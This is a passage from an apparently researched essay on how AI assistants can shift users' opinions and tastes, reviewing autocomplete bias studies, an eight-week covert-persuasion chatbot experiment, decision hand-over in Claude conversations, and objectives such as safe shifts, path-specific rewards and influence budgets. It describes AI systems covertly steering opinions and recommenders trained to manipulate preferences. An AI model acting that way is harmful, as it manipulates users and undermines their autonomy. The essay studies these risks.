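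People also seem to have checked less carefully where they felt understood. Among those who had answered the assistant's questions, 23 per cent pointed out a fault in a part of the decision it had asked about, compared with 37 per cent for a fault in the part it hadn't. The difference between people who were asked questions and those who weren't was smaller (30 against 38 per cent) and could be due to chance. The participants were also considering other people's imaginary problems, and might read more closely if they were spending their own money.

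A company that counted only acceptances would conclude that the questions had improved the service, and would count accepted faulty answers as part of that improvement. If Mina's assistant asked her each afternoon whether she wanted company or quiet, she might then check its proposal less carefully, even if the proposal ignored something more important.

### Autocomplete and opinions

Autocomplete makes the smallest suggestions, often just the next few words. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews while a system suggested phrases with a positive or negative slant. Writers who already agreed with the slant didn't notice it. One writer who had not thought the film was that bad became more negative partway through, and later said that the constant negative suggestions had been convincing. This is one of the few cases that concern a taste, but it is one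 person's account, and the change may not have lasted.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it. Their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards the assistant's view.

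Some of the same researchers then tested whether this happens on other issues and whether warnings prevent it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,582 people and was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing in schools and voting rights for felons. People's opinions moved toward the side the autocomplete favoured, and most didn't realize it was biased. The news aggregator Particle.news puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

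The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

Biased autocomplete also changed opinions more than prepared arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, which attributes this to people writing the biased views themselves. That fits Ariely and Norton's idea that people infer what they like from what they have done. Someone who has written three sentences against standardized tests may take them as evidence of her own opinion, and a warning about the assistant doesn't remove that evidence. But this can't be the whole explanation if people who rejected the suggested text also changed their opinions. They may have been swayed by reading an argument they hadn't considered.

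*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how suggestions enter a person's thinking. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The suggestions came from an opinionated model based on GPT-3, which is now very old, and typically appeared after a two-second pause. Many writers therefore began to judge the assistant's ideas before they had finished thinking of their own. Topics the assistant had suggested were much more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly.

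Some writers may have written about those topics anyway, since the model based its suggestions on what they had already typed. This is less likely to be the full explanation because people said in the interviews that they took a direction from a suggestion and then elaborated on it. They still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

### Writing that becomes more alike

If millions of people receive suggestions from the same few models, their writing may also converge. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports this effect across cultures. According to a summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, Indian writers who used suggestions described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Bhat and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which suggestions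 led people to use shorter sentences and more predictable language.

Convergence in people's writing is weaker evidence of changed preferences than the opinion surveys are, because a writer who accepts a bland description of a festival may love the festival as much as ever. The convergence still matters when an assistant learns about people from what they write. If Mina lets her assistant finish her messages about her weekend, it will later treat its own phrases as information about her, and she will seem more like its other users than she is.

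### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all the autocomplete experiments on opinions, researchers told people what to write about, but in ordinary use a given topic may hardly ever come up. To measure how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people to use it, first for four weeks without any attempt to persuade them. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks.

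For one group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when a conversation offered a natural opening. It was to do this in passing and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

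Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, but the data make a shift of more than about 4 points unlikely.

The effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. On average, the chatbot brought up basic income in only two or three conversations per person over the eight weeks.

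The argument also had little effect on people who encountered it. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who encountered its argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for these people, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations suggested that the chatbot would have many chances to make its argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users with the fewest expected chances, but their opinions moved no further.

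A passing remark may be too short to persuade. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation, while the open one wrote 212. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than championship debaters and professional canvassers did, mainly because the systems could supply more information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speeds and message lengths.

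Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that helps reconcile their result with the autocomplete experiments. During the first four weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be positive about it with some users and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore affect opinions for weeks if people spend a conversation on the topic, just as the people writing essays with biased autocomplete had to spend time on theirs.

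### What this implies for slow steering

The experiment is good evidence against one common fear, that a company could greatly change people's politics through occasional remarks that nobody notices. If small effects had accumulated, the gap between the groups should have grown over time, but the weekly surveys showed no clear trend. The remarks may also wear off quickly. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among everyone who had one in the week before it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

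Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent. It may be a weak one, because these users trusted the chatbot about as much as other users did and sent it about as many messages. A company that tracked only usage might not notice any harm to its business for a long time.

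Unlike this chatbot, an assistant that plans someone's evenings doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because its job is to propose how to spend the evening. Mina's assistant makes 56 proposals in eight weeks on the subject in which it might steer her, while the chatbot made two or three remarks about basic income. Her assistant also decides which options she sees, and it can learn from her responses which reasons work. The chatbot followed the same instructions throughout and received no reward for changing anyone's mind, so the experiment doesn't show how far an optimized assistant could shift someone's habits.

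A taste in music may also respond differently from a political view. People can try a song in three minutes, while participants in the experiment had no way to try living with a basic income. In Stigler and Becker's theory, listening builds familiarity and skill that make later listening more rewarding. People also have reasons to defend a political opinion, such as the friends who share it. They hear opposing political arguments from many sources, but few will ever hear an argument against a playlist their assistant chose.

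Still, trying something can also protect people from being steered. If Mina dislikes a song, she knows at once, whatever reason the assistant gave for it. So she should be easiest to steer among options she finds pleasant enough but has no strong feelings about, which may be how she felt about crime series in January. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so the contrast with music may be smaller than it would be for a subject like abortion. On Spotify, most of the effect of personalized podcasts faded within weeks, which is a reason not to assume that tastes move further than opinions.

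One perception experiment tested frequent exposure to a biased AI outside politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgment. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases in which the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. They had hundreds of exposures in a short time, all on the exact question that the researchers were measuring. The experiment did not test whether such exposure changes preferences, such as taste in music. Finding that out would require running the eight-week experiment with an assistant that quietly favours one kind of music.

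### Users who hand over the decision

Some people ask the assistant to decide for them without being persuaded to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had language models read the conversations. One model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user might come away with false beliefs, let the assistant make moral judgments, or let it take over personal decisions and actions.

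A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. When the researchers also counted moderate cases, they found at least one of the risks in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, where an assistant that plans people's private lives mostly works, and in less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

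In some of these conversations, the assistant called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them as written. A few users came back and expressed regret, including one who said "It wasn't me".

The ratings measure risk rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. A person who asks for a script may get exactly what she would have written on a better day. The researchers found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations, 0.048 per cent for false beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. They found none for moral judgments, but users would be least likely to notice and report that kind of change. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a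 lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and people sometimes have good reasons to let others decide. But if developers train an assistant on such ratings, they will reward it for taking over decisions, whether or not the user would approve on reflection.

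### Feeling in control and being unchanged

Xie and Qi asked people how much control they felt, and Zhang and colleagues interviewed writers about it. Neither team measured whether participants' interests or opinions had changed. Persuasion researchers measure opinions carefully but seldom ask people whether they felt in charge of the conversation.

The autocomplete experiments suggest that an assistant can influence people while they feel in control or miss its bias. Noticing an attempt to persuade doesn't reliably protect people either. In the experiment on basic income, people who had the open conversation were far more aware than the covert group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they changed their views the most.

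People who say they feel in control may mostly mean that they could have refused. The writers could delete any sentence, just as Mina can decline any proposal. In history B, she might truthfully give her assistant the highest rating for control every month while crime series come to fill her evenings. Researchers could measure both the feeling of control and the change in choices by adapting Velez and colleagues' design to a menu of ways to spend an evening and asking people each week how much control they feel.

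## Objectives that limit how far a system changes its users

An experiment can show that an assistant has changed its users only after the change has happened. Designers could also train the system with an objective that doesn't reward changing people's preferences, or that penalizes it. They would have to decide what to compare the changed preferences with and whose judgment of the result should count.

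### Safe shifts

The idea dates to 2022, when Carroll and colleagues proposed checking a new recommender against "safe shifts". These are ways a user's preferences might change that designers trust not to do much harm. The method penalizes the recommender for moving the user's preferences away from safe shifts, and nobody has to specify which changes would be good.

The method starts from a log of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users picked. A neural network takes one user's history and estimates her preferences at the next step. A fixed rule linking preferences to choices turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the log, so it requires no direct data on users' preferences.

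To forecast the effects of a new recommender, designers run it against this network. The recommender shows a list, the network simulates a choice, and both are added to the history the network uses for its next estimate. Many runs give the designers a range of possible futures for Mina under a recommender she has never used. The forecasts should be more reliable if the log comes from many different recommenders, because the network will then have been trained on more kinds of history.

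Carroll and colleagues compare these forecasts with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which makes every change suspect. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, ideally the changes in someone who could see the whole catalogue and fully control how her tastes developed. No such person exists, so they substitute the preferences the user would form under random recommendations.

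The distance from a baseline is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_t, u_t) - r(x_t, u_t^{\text{safe}}) \,\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences under the new recommender, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preferences under the baseline, and $r$ is the item's value by the given preferences. The distance is large if she likes what she gets but would not have liked it had her preferences followed the baseline. Subtracting a share of both distances from ordinary engagement gives, after rescaling, the penalized objective:

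$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, r(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, r(x_t, u_t^{\text{rnd}}) \,\big]$$

Here $u_0$ stands for her initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for her preferences under random recommendations, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

Suppose one policy would lead Mina to value a June evening of crime series at 0.9. The same evening is worth 0.1 by her January preferences and 0.2 by the preferences she would have formed under random proposals. Another policy would lead to a concert worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 by the same three standards. Engagement alone favours the crime series, by 0.9 to 0.6, but the penalized objective adds all three values and favours the concert, by 1.7 to 1.2.

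In the simulation, scores by the three standards came out as follows. Each is a total for one session, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

| Training | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
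| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty got the most engagement, but what it gave users had no value by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised that value and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, though it is 30 per cent. The penalized system's engagement was only about 8 per cent below that of the unpenalized system that looked one step ahead, which is probably a fairer comparison for many existing services.

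The penalized long-horizon system also served users' initial preferences better than their current ones. Their preferences had changed anyway, and the system kept supplying what they used to like. This is a weakness of using initial preferences as a standard. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

The researchers also built the simulated users to be manipulable. The simulation represents a preference as a direction on a circle. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near either of two points on the circle, so a recommender scores higher by moving them there. All the users started with preferences away from those points. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can restrain a system that would otherwise manipulate its users, but not that real services contain such a system or that real people would respond this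 way.

The scores in the table use the simulated users' true preferences. Designers of a real service would have only the network's estimates, which ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the worst one had moved its users. The unpenalized long-horizon system's estimated score was 1.28 instead of −0.08 when measured by initial preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 when measured by preferences under random recommendations. A model like this is therefore more useful for comparing recommenders than for certifying that one is safe.

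### Eight objectives and three users

The penalized objective mixes three standards without specifying which is right. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which specifies a definite standard, using the model in which a user's cognitive state $\theta$ can change from step to step. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the value that a user in state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. Her state is $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end, and $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that she would be in state $\theta$ at step $t$ if the system had done nothing.

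Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for several invented users. Conspiracy content converts one of them, Bob, and clickbait disillusions another, a trusting reader. A third, Derek, is a reluctant poet adapted from Parfit. Left alone, Derek keeps his ambition but doesn't write. If his assistant pushes him to write, he dislikes the life, scoring it −10 per step.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob | Derek | Trusting reader |
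|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Clickbait at the last step |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | News |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta p_t(\theta)\, R_\theta(t)$ | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
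| Constrained | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave the course of preferences unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen state $\theta^*$ | Depends on the choice | Pushes him if $\theta^*$ is the ambitious Derek | Clickbait if $\theta^*$ is the trusting reader |
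| Unambiguously desirable | No single sum; every possible self must do at least as well as without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The case for the real-time objective is that only the person living through a moment should judge it. This objective leads to Bob's conversion but protects Derek, because he would dislike every day of his new life and so produce very little reward.

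The final objective assumes that people judge better with hindsight. Its weakness is that the system can change people before they look back. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because he gives the score after he has become a believer. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring policy makes him write until the last step and then stops, presumably so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the steps. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback can resemble this objective, because people rate an answer after reading all of it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected them.

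Using initial preferences seems to give the system no reason to change what users want, because it ignores every later change, but it can also keep people from changing on their own. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he lost his belief, it would convert him back. Learning his preferences again every month might not help, because a believer would ask to remain a believer.

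Derek's case is more surprising because a system that serves his initial preferences changes them. At the start he wants to be a poet, but his preferences don't include continuing to want this, and the only way to give him that life also makes him averse to it. Suppose he initially values each step of writing at 10 and each step without it at 0. Ten steps of writing then score 100 by his initial preferences, while the poet he has become would score each further step at −10. The system would push him just as hard if he disliked the life ten times as much, because it scores outcomes only by his initial preferences.

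The natural-shift objective allows for development by scoring a system's actions against the preferences people would have formed without the system. A system with this objective would still push Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious and idle if left alone, and his actions would be measured against that ambition. The objective also doesn't reward helping people develop in ways they would not have managed by themselves, which is often the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

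A designer who is convinced that one set of preferences is the right one can give it priority. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a user in that state and ask, so someone has to guess. If the designer instead chooses a state the user can actually be in, such as feeling ambitious, serving the preferences the user has in that state may still move them out of it.

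A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, can't plan to change anyone. But it can still influence users when the influence is rewarded immediately, as when clickbait gets a click from a trusting reader. Myopia also makes a system less capable, and designers can be wrong about whether a system is myopic, as the example of session watch time showed.

### Why the safest rules often permit only inaction

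Only the constrained and the unambiguously desirable objectives avoid harm in all three cases. Under both, the system does nothing, which for the trusting reader means showing ordinary news. Both would also leave Diana, the tired user with an AI personal trainer, on the couch.

The constrained objective rules out any policy that changes how the user's preferences develop, whether for better or worse. If every useful action has some effect on what the user wants, the system can't take any of them.

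The unambiguously desirable objective is meant to allow good influence. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total value that a user in state $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is acceptable only if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the acceptable policies, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any of the user's selves without making it worse for another. This rule extends Pettigrew's idea that a person should approve of a nudge both before and after it. The rule also avoids comparing how strongly different selves feel, which makes it harder for a system to succeed by producing a self with very strong preferences.

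The drawback is that every self has a veto. The original Bob values ten steps of being left alone at 100, and ten steps in which the system shows him conspiracy content once at −10. He therefore vetoes the exposure, even though the Bob who has become a believer would prefer one exposure to none. Diana's numbers are the same, so her tired self vetoes a single nudge.

The rule also gives a veto to every version of the user that the system could produce, including those it never produces. If an assistant is persuasive enough to make Mina despise dance, that version of her can veto the performance in February, so the rule could allow a more persuasive assistant to do less.

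The rule permits action when the possible selves agree. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck self, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which. An assistant could probably also claim a refund on a television, since it is hard to imagine a self who would object. But a person's possible selves disagree on most of the proposals that raise the question of steering. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits no action, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

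### Removing the reward for a changed user

Designers can try to remove a system's incentive to influence its users instead of forbidding the influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's preferences are one of their main examples. Their method trains the system only on the reward that its actions produce by routes other than changing the delicate part.

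Let $Z$ be the user's preferences and $S$ the rest of the world, let $a$ be the action under consideration, and let $\bar a$ be a default action. In simplified notation, an ordinary system maximizes the first of these quantities and a path-specific one maximizes the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_a, Z_a)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[R(S_a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

The path-specific calculation includes the action's effects on the world but uses the preferences the user would have had under the default. Designers can estimate those preferences by simulating a policy they trust, assuming some rule for how preferences usually change, or assuming that preferences stay as they are now.

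Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent could push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent detects that the way is clear and takes the short path. Similarly, if a colleague gets Mina hooked on crime series, a path-specific assistant can start suggesting them, but it gains nothing by getting her hooked itself.

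They also tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations repeatedly show people the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

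Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. The shift in policy views on X casts doubt on this, since it may have been only a side effect of selecting popular posts. Even under a path-specific objective, crime series could take over Mina's evenings if each proposal just followed her tastes at the time.

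The method doesn't help Derek either. Carroll and colleagues class it as a natural-shift objective, so the system is rewarded for his poetry according to the ambition he would have kept without its influence, and his later misery doesn't reduce that reward.

The path-specific reward is also hard to estimate. When a system acts over more than one step, even a large, perfectly randomized trial can't by itself determine how much of an action's effect passed through the user's preferences, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

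### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. In the approach they call Constructive Alignment, a system maximizes its estimate of the user's well-being over a whole period, but may use only policies that meet certain requirements on how her preferences change. They propose five:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants and long-term commitments.
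- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the user is when she looks back from the end of the period.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

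The case of Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating fast food, shows why the list needs all of these objectives. She is content when she looks back, so the assistant satisfies reflective endorsement. It may even improve her inner coherence, because her appetite no longer conflicts with a concern for her health. Epistemic integrity would rule out the soothing if it led her to underestimate the risks. If she knew the risks but had stopped caring about them, bounded influence would be her main protection.

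Kanwal and Tran define the gap at time $t$ as the distance $d$ between the preferences expected under the system's policy $\pi$ and those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

They then set a budget $B$ for the total and a limit $\delta_{\max}$ for each step:

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

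Suppose we measure Mina's taste for crime series by the share of evenings she would spend on them given an equal menu. Without the assistant, this share would stay at 20 per cent. The budget is 60 percentage points summed over all weeks, with a weekly limit of 10. The assistant's suggestions raise her share to 25 per cent in the first week and 30 per cent in the second, where it stays.

| Week | Crime series share | Gap from baseline | Budget spent |
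|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 30% | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 30% | 10 | 35 |
| 5 | 30% | 10 | 45 |
| 6 | 30% | 10 | 55 |
| 7 | 30% | 10 | 65 |

The total passes 60 in the seventh week, although her taste has not changed since the second. Under this formula, a change keeps using up the budget for as long as it lasts, so a craze that ends after a month uses little of it. A lasting love of dance would also keep using up the budget. If the assistant could foresee that Mina would develop one, it would have to leave the performance out or later talk her out of dancing.

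The weekly limit has a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed, but the formula caps the gap itself, so Mina could never be more than 10 points from the baseline, even if she moved gradually over ten years. A real speed limit would cap how much the gap changes from one week to the next. Designers could define the budget in the same way, so that Mina's move from 20 to 30 per cent would use 10 points once and none afterwards. That version would allow lasting discoveries, though changes the assistant had caused could also last.

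Both versions don't account for direction, so a ten-point shift toward dance counts as much as a ten-point shift toward crime series. They also compare averages, so a policy that was equally likely to make Mina love crime series and to make her sick of them might count as causing no change, because the two outcomes would cancel out.

Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the budget should be, how to measure distance, which baseline to use, or who should decide these things. A company that earns money from accepted proposals has an obvious reason to prefer a large budget. A regulator could set a common limit, but people differ in how much they want to change, and someone who has just moved to a new city may welcome influence that would alarm her a year later. Mina could choose for herself, but "60 percentage points" would mean little to her, and the assistant could influence her choice when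 she renewed the budget. It would be safer for her to set the budget before she starts using the assistant, in terms she can picture (such as how many of her usual evenings the assistant may replace), and for any increase to take effect only after a delay.

### No baseline is neutral

A limited search found no test of any of these objectives on real users in 2025 or 2026. Kanwal and Tran report no experiment, and the evidence for safe shifts and path-specific objectives comes from simulations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead presents a mathematical model of people who reduce their own use of a platform to control how far their opinions drift. Reducing use in this way could help only people who notice the drift.

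A test on real users would need a baseline, and every possible baseline also influences people. In the safe-shift simulation, users who received random recommendations drifted toward one of the two points where they chose most consistently, while the trained recommenders drove them toward the other. A random feed also shapes people's idea of what there is to like, based on what is in the catalogue.

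Having no assistant isn't neutral either. Mina's evenings would still depend on her friends, advertising, how tired she was and what other apps suggested. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content also disagree about what to compare against. They have compared algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. A chronological feed can retain effects of the algorithm it replaces, as findings from X suggest, because it still shows accounts that people began to follow while using the algorithmic feed.

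The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that Mina's share of crime series is 30 per cent from the start, with the same budget of 60 points:

| Baseline | Crime series share under it | Weekly gap | Weeks until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| Random proposals | 26% | 4 | 15 |
| No assistant, and a friend who takes her to concerts | 12% | 18 | A little over 3 |

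Choosing the baseline therefore gives someone as much power as setting the budget. The comparison with no assistant also becomes more speculative over time. It may be possible to estimate what Mina would have wanted in March without her assistant, but after five years of daily proposals the estimate would be largely guesswork, and there might be few people without an assistant left to compare her with.

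Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence, since staying close to it would preserve the harm. For an educational assistant, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead. That is sensible, but it requires designers to decide in advance that a tutor's influence is good, and the safe-shift method was supposed to spare them such judgments.

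Designers can learn something about an assistant's influence by using several baselines and naming them before they see the results. If a user's preferences end up far from where they started, from where random suggestions would have taken them, and from those of similar people without an assistant, the choice of baseline can't fully explain the difference. Designers then have good reason to investigate what the assistant did. They still can't tell from the distance alone whether the user found something they loved.

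## Objectives that help users find out what they want

A limit on how much an assistant changes what its user wants applies to Mina's lasting love of dance much as it does to a habit of watching crime series. Some researchers instead reward an assistant for what its user becomes able to judge or do. That would have suited Mina in February, when she needed to learn something before she could form a view about dance.

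### Features that users can't yet judge

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) criticize assistants that meet every vague request with more questions. This approach assumes an expert user, who already has complete preferences and only needs to report them. In their example, someone buying her first hiking boots can tell a shopping assistant her size and budget, but she can't say what lug depth she wants because she doesn't know that the depth of the tread affects which ground she can walk on safely.

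Their alternative, CoPref, models a user who forms her preferences during the conversation. Her preference state at turn $t$, written $S_t$, is the set of features she has a preference about so far. It starts small, and how the assistant can enlarge it depends on the type of feature. She can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as the assistant asks. She can judge an experience feature, such as whether a film builds its tension slowly, only after seeing examples. Most buyers would have to take a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, on trust, so the assistant has to explain it first. Questions work only for search features, although examples and explanations work for those too.

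Saracay and colleagues tested these categories with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, people could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 per cent asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

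The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, but people can answer without having a settled preference, as Slovic's gamblers did. The study therefore shows that examples and explanations make people willing to answer, but not that they would answer the same way a week later.

In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, simulated users reveal some preferences only if the assistant brings up the exact attribute. *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers controls for qualities such as warmth and directness, because writers may recognize preferences they could not have named.

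### How five models did on CoShop

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop to test assistants with CoPref users. It has 300 simulated users, 100 each for clothes, films and books, based on the purchases and ratings of real people. Each user's target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly. A language model plays the user and can draw only on the preferences the user has formed so far.

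The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, in which it may ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches a catalogue of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items and writes a report recommending five. The user picks one of the five, again using only the preferences she has formed, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all of a user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to help the user form them. The highest score any of the five models achieved in any domain when helping users form preferences was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. GPT-4.1 mini, a much smaller model, had the best scores for films (46 per cent) and books (20 per cent). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

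The models mostly failed because they taught users too little. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 per cent when users could answer any question, and 27.7 per cent when some features required examples or explanations. No model explained technical features without being asked. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. In about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a user who asked for more detail about an item got the same features again. With any model, users had formed on average at most 54 per cent of their preferences by the end.

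Uninformed users also made worse final choices. GPT-5.2 included the target in 65 per cent of its reports on clothes, but users picked it only 56 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave users all their preferences and complete descriptions of the five items, users chose the target more often than the assistant had ranked it first.

One intervention tested the explanation more directly by replacing the assistant's descriptions of example items with full ones from the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The model was no better at searching, so the gain must have come from what users learned and could then tell it. Giving the assistant a user's past ratings brought no such gain.

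### Rewarding control over what happens next

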